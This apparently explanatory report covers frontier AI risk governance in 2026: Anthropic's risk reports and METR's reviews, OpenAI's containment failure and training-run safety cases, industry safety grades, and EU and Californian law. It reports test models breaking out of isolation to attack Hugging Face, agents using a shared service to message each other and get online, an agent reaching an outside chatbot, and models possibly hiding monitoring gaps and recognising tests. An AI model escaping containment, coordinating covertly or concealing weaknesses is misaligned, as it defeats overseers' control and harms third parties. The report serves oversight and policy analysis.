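Anthropic also discloses that a sufficiently aware model could predict some gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. When staff asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these. This is weak evidence, because a model with covert capabilities would have a reason to leave them out.

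### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic still thought its arguments would probably support "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

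The incidents added to the known misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to weak operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents also weakened the argument's assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour quickly.

Mowshowitz points out that "very low" was never consistent with the rest of the argument. The total includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would call the overall risk at least low and leans towards medium. Neither he nor Anthropic can settle this by calculation, because the ratings have no strict definitions. If "low" meant 1 to 10 per cent, the product of two low probabilities could be from 0.01 to 1 per cent.

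### The filters that were off

Another part of the August report shows how an unchecked assumption can make a risk rating fail. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models.

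About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

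The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have brought suspicious exchanges to a reviewer's attention, so the barrier that should have revealed the blocking failure was disabled too.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people attacked the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests.

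Anthropic has retrospectively changed its February rating for this risk from very low to low. Better tests of the classifiers would not have prevented the mistake, because they would have measured only how well the classifiers screened the conversations that reached them. The invented company's proof has the same limit, since it covers only commands that go through the gate. A developer could check for such gaps by sending harmless test requests through every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and seeing whether the filters block them.

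Anthropic found this problem and published it, along with figures that made its earlier assessment look bad. A company writing only to persuade readers that its models were safe might have left the problem out. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but he changed his mind about their value because Anthropic chose to disclose so much alarming information.

### What outside reviewers could see

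METR has published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review by saying that the reviewers question the methodology but affirm that the risk is low.

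The reviewers could therefore check whether the argument made sense, but not whether its facts were right. For example, someone who read only the February report could not have discovered that the biological filters were off for contractors.

METR had much more access for its second review, which concerns the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning if AI is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In its example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to having 9 times more computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to having 81 times more. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident about this.

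METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This difference matters because, under the policy, a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic redacts important evidence from a report, it must obtain a full outside review only if it has reached that conclusion.

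In May, METR had been more critical of the equivalent section of the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion could still be true, but the report is meant to give readers grounds for believing it.

METR's greater access came with more secrecy. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. It also warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.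 Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, whereas they can compare the October review's reasoning with the public report.

Future reviews will have different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess.

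*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this isn't enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

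METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that its staff are willing to criticise the company, which partly answers the worry about social ties. The objection about authority remains, because METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas a regulator can refuse to let an offshore platform operate.

The August report also includes a review by Claude, which raised the concern that training could have taught the models to do well specifically on alignment tests. Claude's approval would carry little weight, because relying on it would mean assuming the trustworthiness that Anthropic is trying to establish. A specific criticism is more useful, since people can check it.

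### Compared with a safety case and a PRA

The misalignment section has many features of a safety case, including a stated scope, a hierarchy of claims, evidence for each claim and a list of reasons for doubt. Claim 7, the familiar side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, is one of the weakest parts. Anthropic mostly argues that it thought carefully about the possibilities and found these eight. Mowshowitz objects that having an answer to eight known dangers is little evidence about a ninth, because Anthropic designed its answers with those eight in mind.

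Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, but it keeps Claim 1 unchanged and raises the final rating slightly. Under the stricter rules of Assurance 2.0, this unresolved doubt would leave every claim that depends on Claim 1 unsupported.

The formula resembles a PRA, with scenarios, likelihoods, consequences and barriers. But it gives no numerical ranges, not even broad bands like those in the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues, and does not calculate how one failure could defeat several barriers. Leaving out exact figures is defensible, since nobody has the data to justify them. Still, if Anthropic had used bands, it would have had to decide what "low" means, and the conflict between Claim 8 and a "very low" total would have been obvious.

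The largest difference is that the invented company's managers set a limit on permanent losses in advance. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but outside a few scenarios that depend on its competitors, the policy names no risk rating at which the company must stop. The rating crossed no stated limit when it rose from very low to low, and readers can't tell what a rating of medium would have changed.

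## What do other developers do, and what does the law require?

Anthropic's risk reports assess models that the company already uses or sells. In September 2026, after its own models had broken out of a test that summer, OpenAI proposed that developers argue that a model is safe earlier, before they continue training it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills, with some safeguards reduced to show the models' full capabilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions over a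 weekend.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had separated the agents from each other and from the internet, but both barriers depended on one internal service for fetching software packages. The agents used it to leave each other messages and get online. Reactor engineers learned to look for this kind of failure, which is called a common-cause failure.

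OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that security was inadequate. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

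A developer that leaves a model unmonitored because it seems too weak to do harm is making an inability argument, even if nobody writes it down. If the argument is wrong, the developer also lacks the monitoring that would have revealed the mistake. Suppose a developer judges 100 research models too weak to need monitoring and is wrong about five. All five go unmonitored if it monitors only the models it considers dangerous. If it instead monitors every model and catches nine in ten escapes, most of those five mistakes do little damage.

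The incident doesn't refute every inability argument. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues relies on a model's weakness only after testers have tried hard to bring out its full ability. But a developer must choose the containment for those tests before seeing the results, so the containment has to suit a much stronger model than the developer expects.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the ability that a single round of testing brings out as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so this rule makes such arguments much harder to support. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. However, the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and the model behind the July attack was not one of them.

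The cyber inability argument no longer holds for OpenAI's strongest models under the company's own criteria. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI responded to the break-in with monitoring that checks the model's internal signals at every token and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, adding about 20 per cent to the computing cost. In August, OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone must still estimate a model's capability first, so the same mistake could happen with a model that seems to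 be just below that threshold.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September, while the company had paused training of its most capable models. It proposes that no developer should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, describes three technical subjects that the documentation should cover:

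- **Alignment during training.** The team checks training tasks and scoring programs for faults that would reward cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** The team protects both the sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model runs, and the infrastructure underneath it. Testers keep attacking both, and the company stores records of what the agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
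- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even at the cost of some false alarms.

The documentation then goes through several checks:

1. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
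3. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether its claims are true.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every run that it affects.

The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's complaint that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, and it resembles the rounds of challenge that Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend. Giving auditors access to the evidence would also let them check facts, which METR could not do in its first review of Anthropic's August report.

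A veto for each reviewer is stricter than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time, but a majority would spot it only 50 per cent of the time. But the reviewers all read the same document and work to the same release dates, so they may well miss the same flaws. A research vice-president also has a reason to want the run to continue. To counter this, the guidelines make the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews (凤凰网, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

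Starting at the training stage partly addresses the criticism by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin too late. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

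Dissent reports are useful only if people feel free to write them honestly. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they stayed within their job mandates and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute. They also warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning, which would weaken any safety case that relies on reading it.

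### OpenAI's account of its practice

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four kinds of protection that the company now combines: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The emphasis changes as more people use the model, and the model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

| Stage | Use | Main protections |
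|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by OpenAI's staff, outside isolation | alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier models off the internet with three layers of isolation. It monitors everything these models produce and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. If the control fails, the frontier models in research stop too. Engineers call this failing safe, and the company could specify and test it without understanding the model.

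The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. This leak was minor, but an agent copying data or attacking another company could have done a lot of damage in that time.

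The second stage, internal deployment, is harder to justify. The model can now reach the internet and the company's source code, internal messages and some of its infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Containment restricts the model less at this stage, so safety depends more on alignment, yet OpenAI writes that nobody can currently rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The model must pass further tests before internal deployment, including replays of real coding sessions, but the results could be unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the argument moves from control towards trustworthiness, which is harder to support.

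### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. The case has to show how the company has made the risk manageable. For models that can do advanced AI research, the company also conducts a review before large-scale internal use.

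The company needs a case based on safeguards only if tests show that a model has reached a critical level. If the tests underestimate the model, nobody writes that case. OpenAI's guidelines avoid this weakness because they require documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run. Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability case, so it depends on such tests.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and a panel of seven experts gave the grades:

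| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | no |
| xAI | F | D− | D | yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | no |
| Mistral | F | F | F | no |

The panel praised Meta's analysis of how attackers might misuse its models, but found that Meta doesn't disclose some of its thresholds and gives its board no power over model releases. xAI also has thresholds, but no procedure links crossing one to a release decision. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have dedicated safety teams, and Alibaba Cloud was fairly open about misalignment in its models. Neither company has published a framework, nor has DeepSeek. The panel thought these developers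 relied too much on government rules, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity".

Even the leading developers had weaknesses. OpenAI's executives could override its internal safety advisers, and outsiders couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release over senior management's objections. OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use. In its November account, OpenAI describes running its own tests before internal use, but mentions outside testing only before public release.

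Developers have also become less willing to promise to halt development. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might continue.

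The index is a better guide to what companies disclose than to how safe their models are. It relies mainly on public documents and on a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer, and the institute can't check whether official statements are true. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and some didn't grade every subject. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so the grades partly measure agreement with a political position. OpenAI's overall grade is C in the institute's table but C+ in its text, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident or anything OpenAI changed afterwards.

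### The law in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyber attacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code's chapter on safety and security asks for four things that resemble parts of a PRA or a safety case:

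- **Risk modelling.** The developer identifies systemic risks and works out scenarios that lead from the model to the harm.
- **Risk estimates.** It estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. It may use numbers, but the code also accepts words such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact".
- **Acceptance criteria.** It defines measurable risk tiers in advance, at least partly in terms of what the model can do, and allows a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, it has to act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model.
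- **A model report.** It explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

The model report comes close to a safety case, since it must include a claim, reasons, evidence and conditions that would make it invalid. But the code doesn't require a developer to set out every inference and side-claim, as CAE or GSN would. Unlike Britain's offshore regulator, the AI Office doesn't have to accept the argument before the developer can go ahead.

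California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, choose thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside involvement. They have to report serious safety incidents to the state and face penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore meet the disclosure rules with a weak safety argument if it describes the argument truthfully. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

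Neither the European code nor the Californian law requires a developer to give numerical probabilities or write a full safety case, although Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future rules.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026), so it shows how one company interprets them. The framework covers cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for all of these except manipulation, where its methods are still at an early stage. Its published tiers describe abilities in words. In the second cyber tier, a model removes bottlenecks that prevent small organisations from running attacks at scale. In the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.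 The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that judgement invalid, almost exactly as the European code specifies.

Rules that apply when a developer releases a model can miss accidents during development. The model that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was never going to be released. California's law partly covers such cases by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models and send the state regular summaries. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI is also bound by commitments that state attorneys general obtained from it, covering decisions such as how to supervise a model under test and when to resume after an incident. Competitors with the same problem have made no such commitments.

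### Numerical risk thresholds

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition sets thresholds for how severe the harm must be but not for how likely, so it is unclear whether a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year is "material".

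*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes numerical risk thresholds from the capability thresholds that developers mostly use. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

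They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about harm, and capabilities matter only insofar as they cause it. But risk is much harder to measure than capabilities. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the limit is that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 per year to the chance of a cyber attack that causes $1 billion of damage. If 50 criminal groups a year would use the model for such an attack, it may raise each group's chance of success by at most

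$$\frac{1/1{,}000}{50} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

Analysts would then ask experts which test tasks a model would have to solve before it gave attackers that much help, and those tasks would become the capability threshold. However, nobody knows the number of groups. If there could be 5 to 500, the permitted increase could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000, and the experts' answers would add further uncertainty. Direct measurement is also impractical, because by the rule of three, showing that even a simulated attack succeeds less than once in 50,000 attempts would take 150,000 attempts without a success.

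This is why Goemans and colleagues left a numerical limit out of their template. A developer that wanted to release a model could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the estimate fell below the limit, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the original inputs were better.

Describing a risk in words doesn't remove this uncertainty, though. A developer that calls a risk "low" has still made a judgement about probability, but nobody can tell when it has changed its standard. A numerical limit set before training makes such a change visible. It also lets people compare AI with other hazards, and it forces analysts to state assumptions that a capability threshold leaves hidden, such as the number of criminal groups. The *AI Safety Index* recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make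 theirs measurable.

A limit can be useful even when the estimate is rough. If the plausible range runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the risk is too high wherever it falls in that range. The rule also has to cover cases where the range includes the limit. Requiring the upper end of the range to fall below the limit would give developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty, but with current evidence it might block many models that are in fact safe enough.

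Somebody also has to choose the number, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators can do so most legitimately, because most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not the developer's customers or shareholders. The invented company's managers can reasonably decide how many of their own records to risk, although their customers might disagree. A developer that chose its own limit for mass deaths would be deciding how much risk strangers should bear for its products.
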